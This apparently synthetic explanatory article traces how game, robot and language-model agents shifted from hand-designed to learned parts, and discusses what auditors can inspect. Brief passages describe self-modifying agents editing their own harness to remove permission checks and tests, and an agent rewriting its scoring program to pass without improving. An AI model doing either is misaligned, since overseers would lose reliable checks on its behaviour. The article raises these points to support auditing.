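# From hand-designed to learned agents in multi-agent learning, robotics and language-model systems, and who checks them

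## What hand-designed, learned and self-modifying agents are

In computing, an agent is a system that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing its situation, choosing an action and carrying it out. Examples include a program that plays poker against other programs, a robot arm that clears a table, and an assistant that uses a language model to find and repair a software fault. People used to write most of the parts of such systems themselves. Training and automatic search now produce a growing share of those parts, and some agents continue to alter themselves after release. Both developments change what there is to examine when someone checks an agent.

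The cycle distinguishes an agent from other software. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, exclude a single question put to a model, a fixed database search, and a script that runs the same steps whatever happens. They say an agent must also keep track of its task between actions and take in the results of those actions.

An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into what it does. A person can write one by hand, such as "if the battery falls below a tenth, return to the charger". *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Huh and Mohapatra, 2023) gives a more general form, in which a policy assigns every available action *a* in a state *s* a probability, π(*a* | *s*), and these probabilities sum to one. Reinforcement learning adjusts such a policy by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that scores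 the result, and training shifts the policy towards actions that bring more reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less, so training aims to maximise r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps from now counts as 7.29 today.

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents train in a shared environment. Their goals may agree, conflict, or do some of each. Learning is difficult because each agent's best action depends on what the others do, and the others are changing too. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who throws at random breaks even on average against anybody. Two such players are at a Nash equilibrium, where neither gains by switching strategy alone. But random play also wins nothing on average against an opponent with an obvious habit, as Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Code-Space Response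 Oracles*. Researchers measure how far a set of strategies is from equilibrium by its exploitability, the average amount a player could gain by switching to their best reply while the others keep their strategies.

A robot acts by moving and applying force. One way to choose these actions is optimal control, which computes commands from an explicit model of the robot's physics and a cost function that an engineer has written. Another is to train a network, such as a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction like "put the cup on the shelf" directly into movements. Trial and error is expensive on physical robots. Jiang (2026), in *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, points to the cost of running each attempt and resetting the scene afterward, which simulation largely removes.

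A language model is a network trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. On its own it produces only text, so developers turn it into an agent by surrounding it with software called the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as the equation agent = model + harness. Guo and colleagues divide the harness's work into six jobs. It turns the outside world into something the model can read; chooses what enters the model's limited working text; runs the loop and decides when to stop; converts the model's output into real commands; stores plans, files and logs; and checks or blocks actions before they happen. If the model outputs a command to delete a file, the file is not deleted unless the harness executes the command.

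### Five parts, each hand-designed or learned

A part of an agent is hand-designed if a person wrote its rule or structure. It is learned if training or automatic search found it by trying candidates and scoring them. Both words describe parts, and applying them to a whole agent causes much confusion. For example, SimpleVLA-RL, a method for training robot policies, produces a learned policy. But Jiang records that the set of tasks, the test of success in the simulator and the rule for updating the network were all in place before training began. Anyone who asks whether the resulting robot is "learned" has to say which part they mean, and five parts are worth distinguishing.

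The behaviour is the policy, which acts from moment to moment. It may be a network, as in SimpleVLA-RL or in RAGEN, a system that fine-tunes a language model on the rewards from multi-step tasks. It may also be a program, as in CSRO, a method by Hennes and colleagues that adapts policy-space response oracles (PSRO), a standard method for games. PSRO keeps a pool of policies, computes an equilibrium mixture of them, trains a new network to be the best reply to that mixture, adds it to the pool and repeats. CSRO keeps this loop but replaces the network training with a language model that writes each new policy as a Python function. In the variants that refine their answers, the model receives the program's payoff against the current mixture and writes a better program.

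The objective is whatever counts as doing well. In CSRO, the rules of the game define it. Robotics engineers have to write it as a reward function, and they can easily leave out something they care about. In Eureka, described in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), a language model instead reads the environment's source code and writes the reward function as code. In DigiRL, an agent that operates graphical interfaces, the objective is partly encoded in a neural network, because a model that handles both images and text judges from the final screen whether the agent succeeded.

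A learning algorithm is the rule that turns experience into changed behaviour. In counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a family of methods for games with hidden cards, the computer adds up how much better each action would have done than the current strategy, then plays actions in proportion to their positive totals. Totals of 3, 1 and −2 give probabilities of 75, 25 and 0 per cent. For years researchers improved this rule by hand. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) instead let a language model rewrite three pieces of its code: how the totals accumulate, how they become a strategy, and how the strategies of successive rounds combine into a final average. The resulting algorithm is called VAD-CFR. Memory-R1 is a near equivalent for language-model agents. It uses reinforcement learning to train a separate manager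 that decides which memories the agent should add, update or delete.

A policy operates within a structure that determines what input it receives, which other agents it interacts with and what its outputs can affect. In a language-model agent this structure is the harness, and a system called Meta-Harness searches automatically over possible harnesses. In PSRO it includes the rule that weights the opponents in the pool. Li and colleagues had a language model rewrite that rule too, which produced SHOR-PSRO. In Code as Policies, a robotics example, a language model writes a program that takes the output of the robot's perception and calls ready-made movement routines. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) treats that program as the policy, which is reasonable, though the program is just as much the structure connecting the routines. It is also neither clearly hand-designed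 nor clearly learned, because a trained model wrote it from a few examples, without a search guided by a score.

The last part of an agent is the procedure that improves it by proposing changes to the other parts, testing them and keeping some. People often keep control of this procedure even when all the other parts are learned. The search that found VAD-CFR ran on AlphaEvolve, a system whose loop people designed. The loop picks a promising program, has a language model modify it to reduce exploitability, runs the new version on a few games and keeps it if it works. People also chose the games. With π∗0.6, a robot-control model from the company Physical Intelligence, people make corrections during learning. *Hyperagents* (2026), by contrast, presents a design in which the agent can change this procedure too. The agent that does the task and the meta-agent, which writes the next version,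 are in a single program, and the meta-agent may rewrite any of it, including itself.

The table gives one real system for each part in each field and notes where the part came from.

| Part | Multi-agent learning | Robotics | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | CSRO: program code found by search | SimpleVLA-RL: network weights found by training | RAGEN: network weights found by training |
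| Objective | CSRO: payoffs from the rules of the game | Eureka: reward code from a language model | DigiRL: verdict of an image-and-text model |
| Learning algorithm | VAD-CFR: program code found by search | SimpleVLA-RL: update rule fixed by people | Memory-R1: memory manager found by training |
| Surrounding structure | SHOR-PSRO: program code found by search | Code as Policies: connecting program from a language model | Meta-Harness: harness found by search |
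| Improvement procedure | AlphaEvolve: search loop designed by people | π∗0.6: training with human corrections | Hyperagents: procedure inside the program that the agent edits |

### Frozen, updated and self-modifying agents

How a part of an agent came about is a separate question from whether it still changes once the agent is in use, though people often confuse the two. A learned agent can be entirely frozen, running the same weights and code from release onward. Most language-model agents were still close to this in 2025, when *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (Fang, Peng and colleagues) described systems that people configure by hand and that stay static after deployment.

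A frozen agent can still adapt during a run. A policy in CSRO can store earlier throws and adjust to its opponent over a match of a thousand rounds, and a language model can follow a new instruction given during a conversation. The agent loses these adjustments when the match or conversation ends, and it starts the next run in its original state.

Many agents in use do change, because the maker replaces them. Engineers gather data, train or rewrite some part, decide on a date and put out a new version. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on people's judgements of its answers, is a case of this kind. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, grant that its changes last and aim at improvement, but people were part of the tuning loop and the model did not control it. To a customer, an updated agent may look as though it had learned something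 overnight. The practical difference is that somebody had an opportunity to test the new version before it went out. (Whether the law counts a given change as a modification is a separate question.)

A self-modifying agent changes its own weights, memory, tools or code and keeps the change for later runs. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) sorts existing systems by what they change. Some, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, rewrite the prompts or code they run on. Others leave these unchanged and add to a store they consult later. Reflexion keeps written reflections on its failures, and Voyager, which plays Minecraft, keeps a library of skills. Still others update the model's weights while it answers test questions. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024) treats self-modification as a matter of degree, which depends on how much the system can alter, what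 stays fixed, and how much access it has to its own workings.

Researchers usually call language-model agents that improve themselves "self-evolving", but they disagree about which agents the term covers. In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) require that the changes come from the agent's own experience, that they have a lasting effect on its policy, and that the agent start some of its exploration or learning itself. Lin and colleagues require that some signal of success guide the changes, that the changes outlast the session, and that the agent decide when and what to change without a person approving each step.

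Jiang sets stricter criteria. No human may supply tasks, scores, corrections or approvals once the loop has started. Each cycle must use fresh experience from the current version of the agent, the update must last beyond the episode, and the loop must run more than once. The agent itself must also do at least one of three things: choose the tasks, provide the feedback, or produce the content of the update.

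Self-Refine, in which a language model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its own draft answer, fails this test because it keeps nothing once the answer is finished. SimpleVLA-RL meets all four criteria but fails because its tasks, feedback and update rule come from outside the agent. Gao and colleagues are more lenient and discuss Self-Refine along with the rest, since they decline to draw a hard line in such a young field.

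"Self-modifying" is a broader term than "self-evolving". MemGPT, for example, keeps what it adds to its memory, so later runs can differ from earlier ones. Lin and colleagues class it as an agent that only appends to its memory, and they do not count it as self-evolving because no signal of success determines what it stores. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction, under which a stored record counts only when the agent uses it to change how it later behaves.

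None of Jiang's tests covers whether the loop runs after release. A model that sets its own problems and marks its own answers for weeks in a laboratory can qualify as self-evolving even if it stops changing before it reaches customers. A checker therefore cannot tell from the label alone whether an agent will be the same next month.

### What a checker can inspect

Checking an agent is simplest when a person wrote its rules. The checker can read each rule, work out what it does in untested cases, and ask its author why it is there. Some control programs may be too long for this to work in practice.

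Code found by a search is learned but still readable, so "learned" should not be used to mean "opaque". The policies in CSRO come as commented source code, and anyone who opens VAD-CFR can see that it ignores the first 500 rounds when it computes its average strategy. But no author had a reason for writing the code that way. Where a language model wrote both the code and the comments, the reader also has to check the comments against what the program does. Reading the code doesn't show which lines matter either. To find out, Li and colleagues had to remove components of VAD-CFR one at a time and rerun it.

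Network weights can't be read in the same way. A checker can confirm that two copies are identical, observe how the network behaves on chosen cases, or try to trace what happens inside it, which is a research field of its own. Hennes and colleagues say they developed their method because nobody can verify a black-box policy's strategy by inspection. Most language-model agents are only partly readable, because a person can read the harness but not the model it wraps.

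A checker also needs the version history of an agent that changes after release. The maker of an updated agent can supply a list of releases, each of which somebody could have tested. A self-modifying agent produces a new version whenever it keeps a change, perhaps several times a day, and there may be no record of which version did what unless the harness logs them. If the changes are text or code, a checker can compare two versions line by line and remove the faulty change. If the changes are to weights, an operator who saved a copy of the old weights can restore the earlier agent whole, so Lin and colleagues' claim that nobody can roll back such changes precisely seems too strong in that case. It is harder to remove one bad lesson from the weights while keeping the good ones that came after it.

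The history also has to cover the safeguards. An agent that can edit its own harness can change the permission checks and tests inside it, so a checker who relied on them earlier has to confirm that they are still there.

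## How agent design changed in the three fields

Board games have the clearest record of how people stopped writing agents by hand, because programs have played them under the same rules for decades. Robots and language-model agents changed later and in a different order. In all three fields, people replaced hand-designed parts with learned ones one at a time, and they still designed something at every step.

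### Games

A chess program can rarely search to the end of a game, so it needs an evaluation function to judge unfinished positions. For decades, people wrote these functions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the one in Stockfish, an open-source program that won a leading computer-chess championship in 2016. The function scores a position by adding up weighted features, such as the material on each side, king safety and pawn structure. The developers set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. In a simplified example, if an extra knight adds 3 points and an exposed king subtracts 1, the position scores 2.

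Stockfish combined this with alpha-beta search, which looks ahead through possible moves and skips any line of play that provably cannot change the choice of move. People also wrote rules for which moves to examine first and prepared a book of openings. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a very similar design.

Researchers had been trying for years to build chess programs that learned the evaluation. NeuroChess, from 1995, trained a network on 175 handmade features and won 13 per cent of its games against GnuChess, a conventional program. Meep learned its weights by playing against itself (self-play) and beat human international masters in 13 of 15 games. Both kept the alpha-beta search. According to Silver and colleagues, programs that put a neural network inside such a search could not compete with programs that used handwritten evaluations,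 which were faster to compute.

The change came from work on the game of Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions. It learned first from human games and then by self-play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from self-play alone, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess).

AlphaZero's network takes a position and produces a probability for each move, *p*, and a forecast of the result, *v*, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. Monte Carlo tree search then tries out continuations, favouring moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions and that it has seldom tried. The share of visits each move receives gives a second set of probabilities, π, which is generally better than *p*. After the game ends with result *z*, training adjusts the network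 to reduce (*z* − *v*)² − π · log *p*, plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term corrects the forecast and the second brings *p* closer to π. The improved network then guides the next search.

After four hours of training, AlphaZero had a higher rating than Stockfish. The fully trained version won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish and drew the other 72.

Silver and colleagues list the game knowledge they built into AlphaZero. They gave it the rules, which the search needs to work out what follows from a move. They shaped the network's input and output as grids to match the board, scaled the random exploration to the usual number of legal moves, and counted very long chess and shogi games as draws. They also wrote the search and the training objective, which carried over from one game to the next with almost all the settings unchanged. However, each of the three games needed its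 own network. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well.

MuZero then learned a substitute for the rules. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) train three connected functions. The first turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. The third predicts good moves and the final result from a hidden state. Training only requires the hidden states to give accurate predictions of reward, result and moves over five simulated steps, so they need not resemble a board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it at Go, and could also learn 57 Atari video games, for which no one had supplied rules.

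People still wrote MuZero's tree search, chose the shape of its networks and took the reward from the game. The search seems to have mattered. When Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a version without search on Ms. Pac-Man, using a standard method that learns the value of each action directly, it learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score. The experiment also changed the training objective, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the search. But a fully trained MuZero played Atari well even when it searched only one continuation per move.

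Players in StarCraft II, a war game, see only part of the map and act at the same time, unlike the two players in chess or Go, who see the whole board. AlphaStar, which DeepMind presented in 2019, first imitated human games and then trained in a league of agents, some of which had the role of finding weaknesses in the others. People designed the league and assigned those roles. The shift away from hand design reached the learning rule and the weighting of opponents in 2026, with VAD-CFR and SHOR-PSRO.

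### Robots

Shakey, a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s, planned before it moved. Its engineers wrote down what had to be true before each action and what the action would change, and a planner searched for a sequence of actions that led to the goal. In the 1980s, Rodney Brooks built robots without a central plan. They ran several layers of simple behaviours at once, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, and a higher layer could override a lower one. This structure was very different from Shakey's, but people still wrote the behaviours by hand.

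Engineers relied on optimal control for fast physical movement, usually model predictive control. The computer predicts where a vehicle would go under different commands, picks the sequence that minimises a cost function over a short horizon, carries out the first command and starts again. *Race to Recovery* (Ilie, Cabral and Givigi, 2026) explains that, for a car at the limit of its grip, the computer must solve a hard optimisation problem at every step, which restricts how detailed the model can be, how far ahead the computer can predict and how often it can issue commands. An engineer also has to tune the cost function by hand.

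Reinforcement learning does most of this computation during training. Ilie and colleagues describe a policy that Czechmanowski and colleagues trained to race a one-eighth-scale car, with a reward for progress around the track and a penalty for leaving it. The policy learned to drift without being programmed to, because drifting was the fastest way around the track. Drone racing went through a similar change.

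Training still relied on much of the older engineering. The policy learned in a simulator that calculated tyre forces with a formula people had worked out, and before it could drive a real car, the researchers had to model the delay in the motors and fit the simulator to measurements. They also varied the simulated physics at random so that the policy would not depend on exact values. The vehicle model that Ilie and colleagues use in their own simulator has 53 parameters. Optimal control and the learned policy may therefore rely on much the same physics, but the learned policy needs the equations only during training.

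Robot manipulation moved further away from hand-written models. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from analytical controllers to networks that turn camera images into movements and mostly learn by imitating human demonstrations. Small errors can build up from one movement to the next, so these networks usually produce a short sequence of actions at a time. Demonstrators also do the same task in different ways, and a network that averages two good paths around a cup may knock it over. Methods such as Diffusion Policy address this by refining random noise into one of the possible sequences.

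Developers build vision-language-action models such as RT-2, OpenVLA and π0 by taking a network already trained on images and text and training it further on recorded robot demonstrations. RT-2 divides continuous movements into discrete units, so the network can predict a movement the same way it predicts a word. The network learns to connect camera images to arm movements without a hand-written rule, but people still collect the demonstrations and decide how to represent a movement.

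According to Hou and colleagues, these models have trouble with long tasks, accumulating errors, and working out which earlier action caused a failure. Many researchers have responded by adding a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after an action. Control engineers and the designers of early planners wrote their predictive models by hand, whereas the new ones learn from video and robot data. Explicit prediction has thus returned to robotics in a learned form, much as MuZero learned a model of the game instead of being given its rules.

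### Language-model agents

Language-model agents changed in the opposite order. The model was learned from the beginning, and people then wrote the harness around it by hand. In ReAct, an early design, a person wrote the instructions and the loop, in which the model writes down some reasoning, chooses an action, reads the result and continues.

*Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides the history of the harness into three generations. In the first, which produced SWE-agent and Claude Code, developers read through failed runs and improved the prompts, tools and retry rules by hand. In the second, automatic search tuned prompts, worked examples and the workflows that connect several model calls. In Meta Agent Search, from *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), a model writes such workflows as code within a short framework that people supply.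 These searches did not change the software that trims the history, runs the tools and determines when to stop.

The third generation rewrites that software as well. Self-Harness, for example, groups an agent's failed runs by error message, and the same model then patches its own harness. The system keeps a patch only if results improve on the training tasks and do not get worse on a separate set.

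Training also replaced some prompting. A developer can reward the model for finishing tasks with a browser or a search tool, as in RAGEN and DigiRL, instead of describing in words how to use it. The developer still chooses the tasks and the reward. Fang and colleagues treat this training as one line of research alongside work on prompts, memory and tools, and regard fully self-evolving agents as a long-term goal.

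Shah and Kathrotia's optimisation problem shows most clearly what stays fixed in the newest harnesses. The goal is to find the harness *h* with the highest average score *R* on a set of tasks. The model's weights do not change, the running cost must stay within a budget, and each new version must pass a check that it has not become worse. The search can change only *h*, while the tasks, scoring program, budget and check are set outside the search.

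AlphaZero was given the rules of chess because they were available and exact. With a harness, people keep control of the test because an agent that could rewrite it might pass without improving. Shah and Kathrotia want the scoring program kept where the agent cannot write to it.

### What Sutton, Clune and Brooks made of this history

Two texts from 2019 drew general arguments from parts of this history. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that researchers keep building their own knowledge into agents, which helps at first, but that progress then stalls and the breakthrough comes from methods that use more computation. Within a single project, he explains, the available computation is roughly constant, so adding human knowledge looks like the best way to improve. Over a slightly longer period, computation becomes so much cheaper that methods able to use more of it overtake the rest.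 His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and he recommends two kinds of method, search and learning.

Clune (2019) describes three stages in *AI-GAs*. People first try to program a whole system, then write some components and let learning combine them, and finally let learning produce the whole system. In computer vision, researchers wrote detectors for edges and textures by hand and trained programs on top of them, until networks learned the features too, around 2012. Clune expects the same to happen to machine learning itself. He proposes algorithms that would learn the shape of the network, the learning rule and the environments in which agents train. He thinks hand design will probably stay ahead in the near to middle term, and he is highly uncertain about his forecast that the learned route will reach general AI first. Hu and colleagues cite Clune and Sutton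 as a reason to expect that learned designs will also replace handwritten language-model agents.

People often cite Sutton's and Clune's texts together, but they make different claims, and the history of chess programs shows the difference. Sutton counts Deep Blue as a victory for search over human understanding of the game, but Silver and colleagues describe the strong chess programs of that period, including Deep Blue, as combining search with features that grandmasters had crafted. From 1997 until AlphaZero, the best chess programs used a lot of computation and very little learning. That fits Sutton's claim about computation, but not his view that human knowledge gets in the way. It fits Clune's stages poorly, because the mixed programs of the middle stage, such as NeuroChess, were weaker than the handwritten ones they were meant to replace, and stayed weaker for twenty years.

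Rodney Brooks, the designer of the layered robots, answered Sutton within about a week. *A Better Lesson* argues that the human work has only moved to designing the network, choosing how to train it, and collecting and labeling the data. Image-recognition networks work as well as they do partly because people built in convolution, which applies the same detector everywhere in a picture so that the network doesn't have to learn separately that a cat may appear on the left or on the right. Brooks wants to count everything a solution requires, including the electricity and the human ingenuity. Sutton's essay also grants that convolution stays built in, but the two men disagree about how much that matters.

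Brooks's argument has the least support in games. People refined chess evaluation functions over several decades and had to repeat the work for every new game. AlphaZero replaced this work with a short list of built-in knowledge and one set of methods for three games. Human work moved into designing the network and the search, but a search procedure that works for three games is a better use of effort than an evaluation function that works for only one.

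Brooks's argument is stronger for robots. The racing policy needed a tyre model, a reward and careful measurement of a real car, and vision-language-action models need people to demonstrate tasks. Language-model agents fit his description best. Training produced a model that could do far more than any handwritten program, and developers soon began writing harnesses around it. Search has since taken over some of that writing, as Clune would expect. Neither Sutton nor Brooks measures how much human effort was needed before and after the change from hand design to learning, so their disagreement about the total remains unresolved.

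Clune partly anticipates the objection. He accepts that learning the learning rule shifts the researcher's work to designing environments, and he proposes learning those too. What score an environment generator should then maximise is, he says, a key open question. A direct score for general intelligence would give a weak system almost no guidance, and a cruder one could lead the search into a dead end. The record so far is consistent with this difficulty. Once people can score a part automatically, search can often take it over, and people move on to the scores, the data and the tests. Deciding what counts as success has proved the hardest part to hand over to search, and anyone checking an agent depends on the same decision.

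### Chips, benchmarks and money

A method may also succeed because it fits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Hooker (2020) calls this a hardware lottery. Most of the ingredients of deep neural networks existed by the end of the 1980s, but training them consists largely of multiplying large tables of numbers, which ordinary processors did slowly because they worked through instructions one at a time. LISP and Prolog, then the main programming languages of AI research, suited written logical rules but were clumsy for networks.

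Engineers developed graphics chips for video games and animation, but the chips also turned out to be good at doing many simple multiplications at once. In 2012 researchers at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another group did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

This complicates Sutton's explanation, because the kind of computation that became cheap mattered as well as the amount. It also helps explain why change came late. It does not show that handwritten systems would have won on other hardware, and Hooker says that what would have happened is hard to model. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) observes that researchers can also shape hardware, and that a field's dominant approach influences which tools people build. Chip makers now design for networks that are already commercially successful. *Beyond Moore's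 Law* (2025) warns that this could tie research to Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, at the expense of alternatives such as text diffusion, which lack efficient hardware.

Shared benchmarks probably also helped learned methods, because training needs a number to improve and a benchmark provides one. In the 1970s the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech-recognition competition in which, Sutton recalls, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Later researchers had a common set of images and the 57 Atari games. Systems earned no points on any of these benchmarks for having rules that a person could read or repair. The effect has limits, though, since chess had ratings and tournaments for decades and handwritten programs did best in them.

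Money also encouraged the move to learned agents. AlphaZero's training used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate games and another 64 to train the networks. Brooks complained that only very large companies, and not even large university departments, could pay for computation on that scale. According to Hooker, a new generation of chip costs 30 to 80 million dollars and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers favour methods with known commercial uses. Academic careers may have encouraged hand design instead. Clune notes that universities reward small teams for a few papers a year, and such teams tend to invent one component at a time by hand.

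Publication counts provide limited evidence of the shift from hand-designed to learned agents. Hooker cites figures showing that machine-learning papers grew exponentially in number over thirty years while hardware papers stayed fairly level, but these figures do not separate learned agents from hand-designed ones. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* mentions a study of twenty years of papers from CVPR, a major computer-vision conference, which found that the field had followed Sutton's principles closely. This evidence is second-hand and concerns vision rather than agents. Hou and colleagues survey robots, and Fang and colleagues survey language-model agents, but none of these works measures the change across all three fields.

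### What a list of landmarks leaves out

Sutton, Clune, and Hu and colleagues all argue from well-known successes. We can't tell from these how many teams tried to replace a handwritten part with a learned one, got worse results and never published them. Handwritten controllers that keep working for thirty years also seldom become well known.

Chess is unusual because the failures of learned programs are on record. NeuroChess lost most of its games, and later programs with learned evaluations reached master strength but remained weaker than the best handwritten ones. Someone writing a history of computer chess in 2016 could have concluded from twenty years of evidence that learning was the wrong approach. The opposite conclusion rests on results from 2017. Some fields today may be where chess was in 2016, while in others the handwritten part may stay better. We can't tell from the landmark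 results which fields are which in advance.

The match between AlphaZero and Stockfish doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the computation, because the programs differed in both. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised chips and examined about 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads and examined 70 million. Each program had hardware that suited it, and there is no obvious way to equate the two. Comparing MuZero with AlphaZero is more informative, since both came from the same laboratory and used similar networks and the same kind of search. The main difference was whether people had supplied the rules. Learning the rules made MuZero usable in more games but gave it little or no advantage in the ones AlphaZero already played.

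## Multi-agent learning: human-made and machine-found algorithms compared

Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind offer a cleaner comparison than the match between AlphaZero and Stockfish. VAD-CFR, the algorithm their search found, and the human-made algorithms they compare it with all belong to the CFR family. They run for the same number of rounds on the same small games and differ only in a few update rules. Li and colleagues use an exact calculation, rather than a match, to judge which is better.

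### Regret and exploitability

Regret is what a player would have gained by using one particular action instead of their current strategy. Write σₜ(*a*) for the probability of action *a* in round *t*, and vₜ(*a*) for what that action would earn. The regret is then

rₜ(*a*) = vₜ(*a*) − Σ σₜ(*b*) vₜ(*b*)

where the sum runs over all actions *b* and gives the strategy's own average payoff. CFR's running totals are the sums of these regrets, Rₜ(*a*) = r₁(*a*) + … + rₜ(*a*). Regret matching is the rule that turns them into the next strategy:

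σₜ₊₁(*a*) = max(Rₜ(*a*), 0) / Σ max(Rₜ(*b*), 0)

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If both players start with 50 per cent rock, 25 per cent paper and 25 per cent scissors, paper earns an average of 0.25 a round against that mix, rock earns 0 and scissors loses 0.25. The players' own strategies earn 0 against each other, so these figures are also the regrets. Only paper has a positive total regret, so both players switch entirely to paper. Against paper, scissors would have earned 1 and rock would have lost 1. The totals become −1 for rock, 0.25 for paper and 0.75 for scissors, so both players next play paper a quarter of the time and scissors the rest.

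They keep reacting to each other in this way, and no single round's strategy is much good, but the average over all rounds moves towards one third each. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that the average strategies of two regret-minimising players converge to a Nash equilibrium whenever one player's gain is the other's loss. CFR therefore outputs the average strategy.

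Poker has hidden cards, so CFR keeps a separate set of totals for each information set, a group of situations that look identical to the player who has to act. It weights each payoff by the probability that the deal and the other players' actions would lead to that point.

With *N* players, the exploitability of a set of strategies σ is

(1/*N*) Σ [max uᵢ(σ′ᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ)]

where uᵢ is player *i*'s payoff, σ₋ᵢ stands for the other players' strategies, and the maximum is over everything player *i* could do instead. The player who throws 50 per cent rock loses 0.25 a round to an opponent who always throws paper, because paper beats rock half the time and loses to scissors a quarter of the time. If both players have this habit, each could gain 0.25 by switching to paper, and the exploitability is 0.25. If one of them throws at random instead, only that player has anything to gain by switching,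 and the average falls to 0.125.

### How the search worked

CFR+, a human-made version of CFR from 2014, resets negative regret totals to zero and gives later rounds more weight in the average. Discounted CFR, from 2019, shrinks old regrets by one fixed factor when the total is positive and another when it is negative. Li and colleagues started their search from the code of CFR+ and let AlphaEvolve rewrite its update rules.

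The four training games were three-player Kuhn poker, with a four-card deck; two-player Leduc poker, with a six-card deck and two rounds of betting; Goofspiel, in which players each use four numbered cards to bid for prizes; and Liar's Dice, with five-sided dice. Each candidate program ran for 1,000 rounds on each game and received five scores: its exploitability in each game and the average of the four.

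In each cycle, the system picks one of the five scores at random and chooses a parent program, favouring those that do well on that score. This lets a program that is excellent at one game still have descendants. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then receives the parent's code, some earlier successful programs and a request to improve the code. The wording of the request varies at random. A quarter of the requests are for something unconventional, and a fifth are for simpler code. The model replies with short replacements for particular lines. Edited programs that work join the pool of possible parents. Li and colleagues report the program with the best average score.

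The resulting algorithm, VAD-CFR, tracks the size of recent regrets, which Li and colleagues call volatility, and discounts old regrets faster when volatility is high. By the hundredth round of a game with low volatility, it keeps 99.9 per cent of a positive regret total from one round to the next but only about 39 per cent of a negative one, so an action that once looked bad soon gets another chance. It also multiplies new positive regrets by 1.1 and raises the totals to the power 1.5 before turning them into probabilities, which favours the leading action.

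### Results, and what happened when the researchers took VAD-CFR apart

Li and colleagues compared VAD-CFR with seven human-made members of the family on 18 games, again for 1,000 rounds. VAD-CFR was among the top three on all 18 and the best on 15. In three-player Leduc poker it brought exploitability below 0.001, while most of the others levelled off at higher values. In four-player Kuhn poker it did worse than the best earlier method.

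Fourteen of the 18 games were not used in the search, so this is a held-out test, though a fairly easy one. Eleven of the 14 are other versions of poker, Goofspiel or Liar's Dice, and some are smaller than the games used for training. Only Colonel Blotto, in which players divide troops among battlefields, and two sizes of Battleship come from families that the search had not used.

The ablation tests, in which Li and colleagues removed parts of VAD-CFR one at a time, are more informative than the ranking. They also wrote a stripped-down version, WOP-CFR, in about two dozen lines. It omits the volatility measure and the boost for positive regrets, but keeps the separate discounts, the power of 1.5 and the 500-round delay before averaging begins. It weights each later round by the square of its number.

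They scored each version on a logarithmic scale, where 0 means the same exploitability as VAD-CFR, the full algorithm, and −1 means ten times as much. WOP-CFR scored −0.802 on the training games, so its exploitability there was typically about six times that of VAD-CFR. On the test games it scored +0.119, so its exploitability was about a quarter lower than VAD-CFR's.

One would expect this pattern from overfitting, in which a search adapts its result to the particular cases it trained on. The search kept the volatility measure and the parts that accompany it because they lowered exploitability in the four training games. Across the other 14 games, they brought no overall benefit and may have done slight harm. The score did not penalise length, and four in five requests did not ask for simpler code, so there was little pressure to drop a part that helped only slightly and only in the training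 games.

The evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the two scores. The average that Li and colleagues use discards the top and bottom quarters of the games, so with four training games, the −0.802 is the mean of only two results. The gain on the test games is small. If they decided what to include in WOP-CFR after seeing the ablation results on the test games, those games were no longer fully held out.

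Despite overfitting, VAD-CFR still beat the human-made algorithms on most unseen games. Only some of what the search found carries over to new games, and the overall ranking doesn't show which parts do. Much of what carries over is based on earlier human work. Separate discounts for positive and negative regret totals come from Discounted CFR, and an earlier human-made variant already used predicted regrets to set the next strategy. The search rearranged these ideas, chose new numbers for them and added the long delay.

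#### Why the audit was possible

Li and colleagues could run this ablation because the search had produced ordinary Python. They removed the boost by changing 1.1 to 1.0 and the delay by bypassing one condition. Earlier researchers had trained neural networks to serve as update rules, which can't be edited line by line in this way.

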